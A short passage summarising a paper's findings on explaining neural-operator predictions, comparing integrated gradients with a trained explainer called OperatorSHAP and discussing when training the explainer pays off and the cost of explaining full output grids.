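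Integrated gradients did best here because the network's response was close to additive. But when the output was a yes-or-no decision instead of a number, the method's scores were all zero, because a step function is flat on either side of the step. OperatorSHAP, a trained explainer like FastSHAP, still worked on such outputs. Training it is worthwhile only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaces.

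Each set of scores explains the prediction at a single grid point, and the tests covered three such points per input. Explaining the whole predicted field on a grid of 1,024 points would take 1,024 sets of 1,024 scores, or about a million scores. According to the paper, users of much finer grids will probably have to merge neighbouring points into larger cells, which could hide a sharp local peak.
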